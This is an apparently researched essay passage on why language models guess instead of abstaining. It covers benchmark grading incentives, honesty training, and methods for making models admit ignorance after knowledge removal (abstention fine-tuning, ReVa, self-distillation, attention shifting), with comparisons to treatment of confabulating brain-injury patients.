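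The bound applies to models straight from pretraining and is informative only when δ is small. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with too much or too little probability above the threshold could lower its loss just by rescaling. Gradient ascent and NPO do not minimise that loss on the forget set, so the bound doesn't extend to removed facts. A removed birthday is only analogous to one the model never saw. TOFU's reference model is a closer match, because the 20 missing authors were never in its training data.

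### Why grading rewards a guess

This doesn't mean that a finished model has to make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a database or with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Developers could in principle train a language model to be similarly cautious after pretraining. In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why developers mostly haven't.

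The explanation is familiar from school exams. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, students should never leave a blank. Suppose a model has probability p of being right. Under ordinary grading a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays whenever p is above zero. If each error costs L points, a guess earns

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points this becomes 4p − 3, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses.

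| Chance of being right | Guess under ordinary grading | Guess when an error costs 3 points | Abstaining under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.25 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 | 0 |

Two hypothetical models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard. With the three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first still scores 60 and the second scores −44.

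Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6, while an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful. Using language models as judges may also discourage admissions of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that such judges favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and that models trained on such rewards learn to sound confident and fluent.

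The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to test scores, and a benchmark score is not usually a training signal. Kalai and colleagues assume that scores shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and which model to release. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper tests it. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk.

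A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that developers can resist the pressure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

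As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when they carry a large one. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this, since separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

### Is scoring really the cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, only extends patterns of text. In their view, it must always produce another token and has no internal way to detect that a fact is missing. They think rewards might change how often it says "I don't know", but it would be reproducing one more pattern, with no basis for judging when to say it.

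This criticism overlooks the pretraining bound, which is half of the argument it attacks and doesn't involve rewards. The claim about missing facts is also too strong. Ferrando's team and Anthropic both found internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, and changing those signals changed whether the model abstained. A weaker claim still holds, which is that these signals depend on the name rather than the particular fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the check fails. They report that it stopped every false answer. This is good evidence that an external check works, but it can't show that the model is incapable of checking internally.

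Another objection comes from the theory of computation. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply, in OpenAI's summary of their paper, that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true. If any departure from the true answer counts as a hallucination, "I don't know" counts too, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that abstains whenever it would otherwise answer wrongly.

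Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) raise a harder objection in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They agree that incentives matter but doubt that models can tell which of their answers are wrong. In the studies they review, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, so it would answer 36 out of 100 questions correctly instead of 75. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or more.

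On this account, developers have a reason to let a model guess even without leaderboards, because guessing produces some correct answers that users want. New scoring rules would change how cautious developers make their models, but a cautious model that can't reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would still withhold many correct answers.

Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and include a hedge that matches its own tendencies, so that "I'm not certain" means it might well answer differently if asked again. The hedge can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. This may not help much after a removal. In the civil engineer example, two steps of gradient ascent left the model with a probability of 0.89 for "teacher". Such a model would answer "teacher" about nine times in ten, so it could express confidence and still match its own tendencies. This is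 an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has tested it on a real model.

### How honesty training works

Developers who want a model to abstain first have to find out which questions it can answer. They usually ask it each training question several times and compare its replies with the correct answer. If it is right in eight attempts out of ten, they label the question as known and train the model to give the answer. For a question it gets right only once in ten, they train it to say "I don't know". Choosing the cutoff is the same decision as choosing the 75% threshold above. R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty*, both from 2023, are early examples of this approach, and later methods mostly change the steps after labelling.

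Preference training uses pairs of replies. For questions the model can't answer correctly, "I don't know" is preferred to a false answer. For questions it can, the correct answer is preferred to "I don't know", to stop the model from abstaining on everything.

A third option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose it gives an answer with stated confidence q and loses (1 − q)² points if it is right and q² if it is wrong. When its real chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

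p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Under a squared-error penalty, a model's average loss is smallest when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, a model that says 50% loses 0.25 on average and one that says 90% loses 0.41, so bluffing raises the loss. A rule can then make the model abstain when its confidence is low.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exam arithmetic to training by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can confirm. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Showing the models examples of abstention beforehand also helped when done carefully. The experiments include competition mathematics, where a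 model can check its own steps, so it is unclear how well this would work for facts such as someone's birthday.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Without that extra reward, this kind of reinforcement learning scores answers during training the way an ordinary exam does. It therefore tests the incentive argument more directly than leaderboards do.

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs. The team made several of the datasets by deleting everything except the final question from ordinary maths and science problems.

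They tested Tülu 3, a Llama-based model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised training on examples and then preference training mostly improved abstention, but supervised training made it sharply worse on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention. The incentive argument predicts this drop, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

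Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, s1.1 and a Llama version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the subjects of that training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Both models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, so a right-or-wrong reward can have affected them only through the models they imitated.

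The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also found that reasoning models keep answering maths problems that lack necessary information, and they think the models can often tell. If so, the failure in these cases is in moving from doubt to abstention. An instruction listing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues don't think this fixes the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

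These results call for caution because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judge that decided whether a reply was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time. More importantly for knowledge removal, nobody could answer most of the questions, and the models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows. A removed fact, by contrast, has an answer that one particular model has lost. The closest match is a set of questions about events after the model's training, on which the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

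### Error rates in 2026 and the price of caution

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They published scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, and the difference between the two is the error rate. The figures in the table are accurate to about a percentage point.

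| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Abstained, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Three of the four models almost always answered, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were wrong nearly half the time. The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but roughly a fifth to a third of the answers it withheld had been correct. Losing those correct answers lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use the safeguard.

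When told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, the models abstained more often. All four still scored below zero on the equivalent scale with error penalties of 3 and 9, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave, respectively, were right. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows that knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. According to the blog Live in the Future, it set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one almost nine times in ten, so it abstained on only about 5% of all questions.

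Instructing a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. For GPT-4o, this cut unsupported answers from 30% to zero, but it also made the model abstain on one of the ten questions it could have answered. A safeguard based on consistency missed most cases where two supplied sources contradicted each other, because the model picked one source and stuck to it.

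### When the knowledge changes but the policy doesn't

Honesty training labels each question according to what the model knew when the labels were made. They stay the same if some of that knowledge is later removed. How the model then responds to those questions depends on what it learned from the labels.

The model may have largely memorised the labels. A question about Hsiao's father would have been labelled as known, so training would have rewarded the model for answering it, and it will go on answering after the removal. It may instead have learned to answer when it sees a cue such as a familiar name. That policy works only as long as the model has stored facts to go with the names it recognises, and removing a fact can leave the name familiar. Even a policy based on a real signal of missing knowledge could fail if the removal method disrupts the representations from which the model computes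 that signal.

A model can lose many points on the exam by following an outdated policy. Suppose it answers questions about familiar authors because it used to get 90% of them right, which earned 0.6 points per question with a three-point penalty for wrong answers. If removal cuts its accuracy on some of those authors to 5% and it keeps answering, it loses 2.8 points per question about them. It keeps answering because its old confidence still exceeds the threshold, which is still correct.

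Machine-learning researchers call the general problem distribution shift, which means that a system meets cases unlike those in its training. Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes of hallucination, but they are referring to unusual questions, whereas knowledge removal changes the model and leaves the questions the same. None of the studies described above trained a model to be honest, removed facts from it and then checked whether it declined to answer questions about them. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Fu's team, in which training on new facts usually made models worse at judging what they knew.

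Removal benchmarks may add another incentive problem. TOFU's forgetting score does not distinguish a made-up occupation from an honest "I don't know", so developers who choose a removal method by that score have no reason to prefer one that leads the model to admit ignorance.

### A habit of answering or a damaged check

Patients show why it matters whether a false answer comes from habit or from a failed check. Shimamura and Squire's amnesic patients guessed because the researchers encouraged them to, much as ordinary grading encourages a model to guess. They could still tell their better answers from their worse ones, so different instructions would probably have been enough to make them abstain more.

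Penalizing wrong answers would do little to help a patient like Henry, who was sure that he had been married for four months. Someone who is 95% sure of a false memory will answer even when a wrong answer loses three points. Such a patient needs a better way to check his memories, or someone else to check them.

The same division should hold for models, although this is an inference and the mechanisms differ. If a model has a usable signal that it lacks the fact but training has taught it to answer anyway, developers can change the rewards or the instructions. If the signal is missing or wrong, rewarding abstention will make the model abstain more often on retained facts as well as removed ones. Developers then need to train the signal itself or add an outside check like Ackermann and Emanuilov's oracle. An outside check is awkward in privacy cases, because a database that can confirm the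 removed fact has to contain it.

GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest how to tell the two apart. When Kalai and colleagues told the model that only correct answers earn credit, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had originally chosen to give. The model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and the instruction was enough to make it answer them.

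Researchers could run the same comparison on a model before and after a removal, first telling it that wrong answers carry no penalty and then that they do. If the second instruction eliminates false answers about removed facts but preserves correct answers about retained facts, the problem was mostly a habit of guessing. If the instruction has no effect, or the model withholds right and wrong answers alike, the check or its link to abstention has probably failed. The test also needs a control for whether the model can still follow instructions at all, because losing that ability would also make the instruction ineffective.

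Gu's team came closest to this when they told models to refuse if they weren't confident, but the instruction made little difference after RMU. This suggests that the models weren't simply lacking permission to abstain. However, Zephyr rarely abstained before the removal either, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether RMU damaged the model's check on its own knowledge or Zephyr's earlier training had never connected that check to "I don't know".

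## Training models to admit what has been removed

If a model has lost a fact and nothing stops it from making up an answer, developers could try to train the missing check. Clinicians have tried something similar with people. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Mónica Triviño and three colleagues describe a trial in Granada with 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months after a stroke, head injury or other brain damage. All of them gave false answers and acted on their false ideas.

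### A treatment for patients

Ten patients received nine sessions of treatment over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as words, pictures, news stories or photographs from their own life. They recalled the items straight away and again ten minutes later. They also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it came from the therapist or themselves.

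The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original items again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. The instructions included "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing." To measure the effect, the team ran three sessions without feedback before and after the three weeks, using items that never appeared in the treatment.

| Average per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
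|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers (of 72) | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

False answers fell by almost three quarters in the treated group. The patients also gave nearly twice as many correct answers and left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so the drop did not come from answering less often.

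However, the treated patients' memory did not improve on standard tests. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment too, bringing the total treated to 15. When tested after a delay, these patients recalled an average of 1.9 words from a 16-word list before treatment and 2.1 afterwards. But the number of false words they added in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4, and they mistook fewer new words for words on the list.

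It isn't clear why correct answers rose in one task and not in the other. During treatment, patients were also told to pay more attention to what they were studying, so they may have got better at storing the kind of material used in the trial. Or they may have kept searching after rejecting a false answer and found the right one. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gain, because the patients waiting for treatment saw the same test items twice and hardly improved.

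The benefits seem to have extended to daily life. According to relatives and therapists, 13 of the 15 treated patients stopped acting on false ideas completely, while all ten patients waiting for treatment still did so every day at the end of the wait. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, patients were not randomly assigned to groups, and the therapist knew who had received treatment. The evidence that the effect lasted beyond 18 months comes from one patient. The trial also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so the treatment may not work for most people with Korsakoff syndrome.

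The trial suggests a fifth prediction, that training a model to check its answers will reduce false answers without restoring the removed facts. This is an inference from patients, and the trial supports it only in part, because the treatment trained attention and source judgements as well as checking. The prediction is also stricter for models. A patient can search again for a picture they saw ten minutes ago, but a model can't find a fact that has been removed completely, so its false answers should turn into abstentions. If the training made the model give more correct answers about the removed facts, those facts were still there.

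Triviño and colleagues doubt that three weeks could rebuild an ability the injury had destroyed. They think the patients could still check their memories but weren't doing so, because a false memory came to mind without any competitor that might have raised a doubt. If a model likewise has an unused signal that a fact is missing, a little training could connect that signal to "I don't know".

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

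The most direct method is abstention fine-tuning, a form of substitution in which the new answer is always a refusal. Yuan and colleagues' version uses 100 refusal templates. The method's main side effect is that the model also refuses questions it should still answer. In TOFU, a question about a removed author's father looks much like one about a retained author's father, so a model can easily learn to refuse both. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain losses did not prevent this, so they added an answer-preservation loss meant to keep the model answering the retained questions.

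When Gu and colleagues applied this combination to models that still had the knowledge, it mostly masked the facts. They therefore also tried abstention fine-tuning after RMU had removed much of the knowledge. Zephyr then abstained on 63.41% of questions, up from 1.36%.

They then tested whether the model would stand by its abstentions. They did not repeat the question. Instead, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply only "Yes" or "No". Their combined score is

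abstention after two rounds = share abstaining at first × share of those abstentions that hold

An abstention holds if the model answers "Yes" or refuses again when asked a single mild follow-up question. After abstention fine-tuning, only about 41% of abstentions held, which brought the combined score down to 26.17%.

The fine-tuning also seems to have made the model somewhat worse at other tasks. It answered 1,512 of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,597 after RMU alone, and followed instructions 86.8% of the time, down from 98.4%. Some of the lost correct answers could be needless abstentions, but Gu and colleagues don't count those separately.

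### Moving the internal state towards refusal

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains the model's internal representations rather than its wording. They start with an RMU model and ask it 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. The prompt strongly urges the model to admit ignorance. They record the model's internal activity just before it replies and average it over the 20 questions to get a vector r, which represents the model's state when it is about to say it doesn't know.

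They then train the model on text from the forget set with the loss

L_ReVa = average over tokens of ‖h(x_forget) − c·r‖²

where h is the representation at a chosen layer and c sets the length of the target. This is the forget half of RMU's loss with r in place of the random vector u, so it moves the representations towards a state that usually comes before a refusal. A heavily weighted retain loss keeps the model's handling of ordinary text in place. The best results came from layer 18 of 32, and training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for abstention fine-tuning.

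ReVa's model abstained on 60.86% of the questions, slightly fewer than after fine-tuning, but about 75% of its abstentions held, for a combined score of 45.42%. It answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, almost as many as after RMU alone. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed material was 30.56%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the knowledge did not come back. ReVa did even better when applied to BLUR, the later variant of RMU, with 64.31% abstention and a combined score of 63.00%.

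However, a model that tends to say "Yes" will pass the follow-up question regardless of what it knows. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues asked the models whether their earlier answers to common-sense questions were reasonable, again allowing only "Yes" or "No".

| Method | Abstentions that held | Called its own earlier answer reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, then abstention fine-tuning | 41% | 83.0% |
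| RMU, then ReVa | 75% | 91.0% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 98% | 95.4% |

The model that answered "Yes" most often in one test also did so in the other. Three models are too few to prove anything, but part of ReVa's apparent stability could be a general tendency to answer "Yes".

A longer test avoids this problem by rewording its follow-up questions. ReVa's abstention rate was 63.98% in the first round, 51.52% in the second and 25.49% in the fifth. By then, the model was answering about three quarters of the questions. It scored close to chance on multiple choice, so most of these answers were probably false, and a persistent user could still get it to confabulate.

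### Separate training for forgetting and for abstaining

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, use a method called Forget-Aware Self-Distillation to train both abilities at once in models that take images as well as text. They tested it on a benchmark of 500 invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, and removed the model's knowledge of 5% of them.

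One part of the training suppresses the answer by applying NPO's loss only to the words that state the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", for example, it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood".

Another part teaches abstention, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The researchers tell the teacher that it has no information about the person and should say only that it doesn't know. The model in training, the student, writes its own replies and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Because the student trains on its own text, it also learns how to continue a reply that starts badly.

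That creates a difficulty. If the student has already written "Jasper", the teacher is likely to continue with "Norwood" in spite of its instructions, since it still knows the name. Copying the teacher would then reteach the removed fact. The researchers therefore mask the answer, which means setting the probability of its tokens to zero and scaling up the others:

masked probability of v = p(v) ÷ (sum of p over all tokens that are not blocked)

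The mask always blocks the first token of the answer, but blocks later tokens only when the preceding part of the answer has just appeared. Otherwise, it would also block harmless words that contain the same tokens.

This is the same proportional rescaling as in the civil engineer example, except that the teacher's instructions have already made abstaining likely. If the frozen model gave "civil engineer" 0.30, "I don't know" 0.60, and "teacher" and "doctor" 0.05 each, masking "civil engineer" would raise "I don't know" to 0.86 and the two false occupations to only 0.07 each.

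A third part of the training protects retained facts. For questions about other people, the frozen copy receives the correct answer and teaches the student to give it. Removing this part made the model refuse every question about retained facts. With it, the larger of two Qwen3-VL models refused 1.16% of them.

### Does the model avoid the right answer?

Chen and colleagues want the model to stop consistently ranking the right answer first, but not to consistently rank it last either. If the model always ranked the right answer last among four options, anyone could recover it by picking the lowest-ranked option.

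The smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, got 1.67% of its multiple-choice questions about removed people right. The test let the model abstain and counted abstentions as wrong, so this score doesn't show how it ranked the options. If it had picked an option every time, a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing would suggest that it was avoiding the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues report forced-choice results, with no option to abstain, only for the 8-billion-weight model. Its accuracy fell from 64.17% to 15.83%, or 19 of 120 questions. This is also below chance, since guessing would give 19 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time. However, the model ranked the right answer second 36 times, third 36 times and last 29 times. Picking the lowest-ranked option would have been right 24% of the time, no better than guessing. Discarding the top-ranked option and guessing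 among the other three would have been right 28% of the time.

The order of the options also affected the result. When the researchers rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, average accuracy was 27.71%. If the original order was one of the four rotations, the other three must have averaged about 32%, slightly above chance. On this evidence, the larger model roughly meets the rule, although it may have kept a little knowledge.

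One result is harder to reconcile with the rule. The researchers also started the larger model's reply with "The correct answer is:", and it then gave the right option in only 2 of 120 cases, again 1.67%. They take this as a sign that the knowledge cannot be recovered. But the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model chose an option each time or still said "I don't know". If it chose an option, it was avoiding the correct one, which is the behavior they want to rule out. If it said "I don't know", the test failed to get around its abstention.

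Their own control experiments also cast doubt on how separate the two kinds of training are.

| Larger Qwen model | Correct when it may abstain | Correct in forced choice | Quality of abstention (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.00% | 15.83% | 4.42 |
| Without suppressing the answer | 42.50% | 50.00% | 4.10 |
| Without abstention training | 53.33% | 58.33% | 1.09 |
| Without masking | 16.67% | 21.67% | 4.50 |

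GPT-4o-mini graded the abstentions on 50 open questions. Suppressing the answer without abstention training barely reduced forced-choice accuracy from its original 64.17%. Forgetting therefore depended on combining the two, and the paper doesn't explain why. Masking clearly reduced leaks when the model was free to abstain. In forced choice, though, the model trained without masking scored closer to 25%, so by the paper's rule it did at least as well.

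The most serious weakness appears with altered photographs and reworded questions about the same removed people. The smaller model's open answers to the original questions shared no words with the correct answers. On the altered set, the overlap was 0.348, slightly higher than the model's score of 0.319 before any removal. An abstention shares almost no words with a correct answer, so the model must have resumed answering many of these questions. Rewording alone had little effect on the larger model, which suggests that the changed photographs were the main cause. A model that has learned to abstain about one picture of a person may still make things up, or reveal the removed information, when it sees another.

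### Drawing attention away from the fact

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, try to prevent false answers without teaching any particular reply. Their method, attention shifting, changes how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. These amounts, called attention weights, add up to one. The researchers first hide each token in turn and measure how much this changes the model's uncertainty, to find the tokens that matter most for the fact. They then compute new weights:

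new weight = a × (1 − λ) ÷ total, for a fact-bearing token
new weight = a ÷ total, for any other token

Here a is the old weight, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and dividing by the total makes the new weights add up to one. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first carries the fact. With λ = 0.9, the weights become 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. The researchers train a small set of added parameters until the model's attention follows the new pattern. On retained text, they train the model to attend slightly more to the important tokens.

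In a test on five TOFU authors, GPT-4 judged that none of the model's replies repeated a removed fact or was a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose to 5–7% when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise to them. Accuracy on other invented authors rose from 70% to 76%, so the model doesn't seem to have started refusing questions about them.

A hallucination rate of zero doesn't mean the model admitted ignorance. GPT-4 counted only coherent false answers as hallucinations, so it didn't count broken text. Asked about the birth of Jaime Vasquez, one of the removed authors, the model began "Jaime was born on" and trailed off. Asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, it replied, "Nobody knows." TOFU gives her birthplace as Brussels, so this is a false denial, not an abstention. It is still less harmful than the answer a competing method produced, that she was born in London.

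Tan and colleagues describe the result as suppression of behaviour and accept that traces of the facts may remain in the network. They did not measure abstention itself, and their method may prevent false answers by making the model unable to finish them. It therefore supports the fifth prediction less than its hallucination rate suggests.

### Training the judgement itself

The methods described so far train how a model responds to a removed topic. Fu and colleagues instead train the model to judge whether it can answer, which is closer to what the patients practised. Their experiments added facts rather than removing them, but the same approach could also work for removal.

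They use two separate sets of added weights, one for knowledge and one for judgement. To teach a new fact with little disturbance to the model, they take an answer it wrote itself, replace only the wrong words and train on the result. They save copies of the model as it learns, check which questions each copy can answer, and train the judgement weights to predict "yes" or "no" for each question. The right label for a question can be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the model can't succeed by memorising one label per question. In ordinary honesty training, such memorising can leave a model with an outdated policy.

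In the last stage, the model writes some reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It earns 2 points for a correct answer and loses 2 for a false answer to a question it can't answer. If it declines, it earns 0.5 points when it can't answer and loses 1 when it could have. Under these rewards, a model that always answers correctly when it can should attempt a question whenever the chance that it can answer exceeds about 45%, so the training still allows a good deal of guessing.

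| Qwen2.5-7B on new trivia questions | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgement | Said it could answer, but was wrong | Said it couldn't, but was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After learning new facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| With judgement training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| With the final stage | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The third column of figures is a share of the questions the model got wrong, and the last is a share of those it got right. By the end, the model had become much better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, while its accuracy had changed little. But it still classed 43% of those questions as ones it could answer, and it would have withheld more correct answers than the original model.

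In a simpler experiment, which separates judgement from knowledge more cleanly, Fu and colleagues trained seven models on the yes-or-no judgement alone. The AUROC rose in all seven, and accuracy changed by at most three points in the six larger ones. Of these studies, this one best supports the idea that a model's check can improve without any change in what it knows. The training does not always reduce false answers, though. In three of the seven models, the share of wrong answers that the model had expected to get right rose, because the training also made the model say "yes" more often.

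The training may also fail completely. Two older Llama 2 models learned new answers, but their judgement stayed at chance (an AUROC of 0.500) however the team trained it. They may have had no signal that the training could use.

### How the methods compare

The studies used different models, facts and measures, so the table can't rank the methods. It does show where each one is weak.

| Method | False answers | Holds when asked again | Masked knowledge | Effect on retained facts |
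|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention fine-tuning after RMU | Answered 37% of questions, probably mostly wrongly | 41% of abstentions | Mostly gone after RMU | 85 fewer correct general answers than RMU alone |
| ReVa after RMU | Answered 39%, probably mostly wrongly | 75%, but only a quarter of questions still got an abstention by round five | 31% on multiple choice | 5 fewer correct general answers |
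| Self-distillation | At most 25% when free to abstain | Fails on many altered photographs | 16% or 28% in forced choice, depending on the order of options | 1% needless abstention |
| Attention shifting | 0%, or 5–7% for altered questions | No figure | Traces may remain | Accuracy on other authors rose |
| Judgement training | Expected to succeed on 43% of its errors | No figure | Not relevant, as the facts were new | 18% needless abstention |

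Chen and colleagues' method has the best results on the people and pictures used in training. Gu and colleagues tested their model's abstentions under more pressure, which may be one reason the abstentions look weaker. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same model and forget set, ask each question over several rounds, and include forced-choice questions and questions about retained knowledge.

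### A new habit or self-knowledge?

A model that abstains reliably may have learned only to say "I don't know" when it sees certain names or topics. Gu and colleagues make this objection to abstention fine-tuning, which they think links particular trigger patterns to a stock phrase. The objection applies less to the treated patients, who improved in daily life and on items they had not practised with. They also gave more correct answers and fewer false ones, whereas a habit of keeping quiet would have reduced both.

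A habit would be good enough for some purposes. Someone who wants a model to stop discussing her private life may not care why it abstains, as long as it does so every time. But a habit covers only the cues it was trained on, and the altered photographs show how easily a new cue can fail to trigger it. A habit can also persist after it is no longer needed, for example if a developer restores a fact and the model keeps answering that it doesn't know.

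To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model knows and keep the questions the same:

dependence on knowledge = abstention rate without the fact − abstention rate with the fact

The value would be near zero for a pure habit and near one for an ideal check. Two of the control experiments come close to this comparison, but their results conflict.

When Chen and colleagues left out the suppression, their model still picked the right answer on half of the forced-choice questions. Yet its abstentions on open questions scored 4.10 out of 5, close to the full method's 4.42. The model had learned to abstain on questions about information it still retained, apparently out of habit.

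ReVa gave the opposite result. It made the model abstain on 60.86% of questions after RMU, but on only 2.43% without RMU. The difference may be due to the missing knowledge, or to the way RMU pushes all text on the topic towards one point inside the network, which may make a refusal easier to attach. In the second case, the model could have learned to abstain whenever RMU has scrambled its representation of a biology question, even if it can still answer. The model also rarely chose "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions (7% in one of the paper's tables, 3% in another), about as often as it picked an irrelevant sentence in the same position.

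Fu and colleagues' judgement training improved the AUROC on three other sets of questions without further training, so the model had learned more than a list of topics. But when they kept the judgement weights fixed and taught the model two more batches of facts, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrong answers that the model had predicted would be correct rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the judgement after each batch kept the AUROC near 0.80. A learned check can therefore go out of date, and developers would probably have to retrain it after each removal.

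A more decisive experiment could use invented people, as TOFU does. Researchers would remove facts about all of them but train the model to abstain on only half. If the model can tell what it no longer knows, it should also abstain on the other half, which a habit tied to particular names would not make it do. The researchers would then teach some of the removed facts back through ordinary prose, without any questions or refusals. A model that checks its own knowledge should start answering questions about the restored facts and still abstain on the rest. Because any further training might weaken the habit of abstaining, a control copy would learn the same amount of new but unrelated material about the same people. If that copy also started answering questions about the removed facts, the extra training had only weakened the habit.
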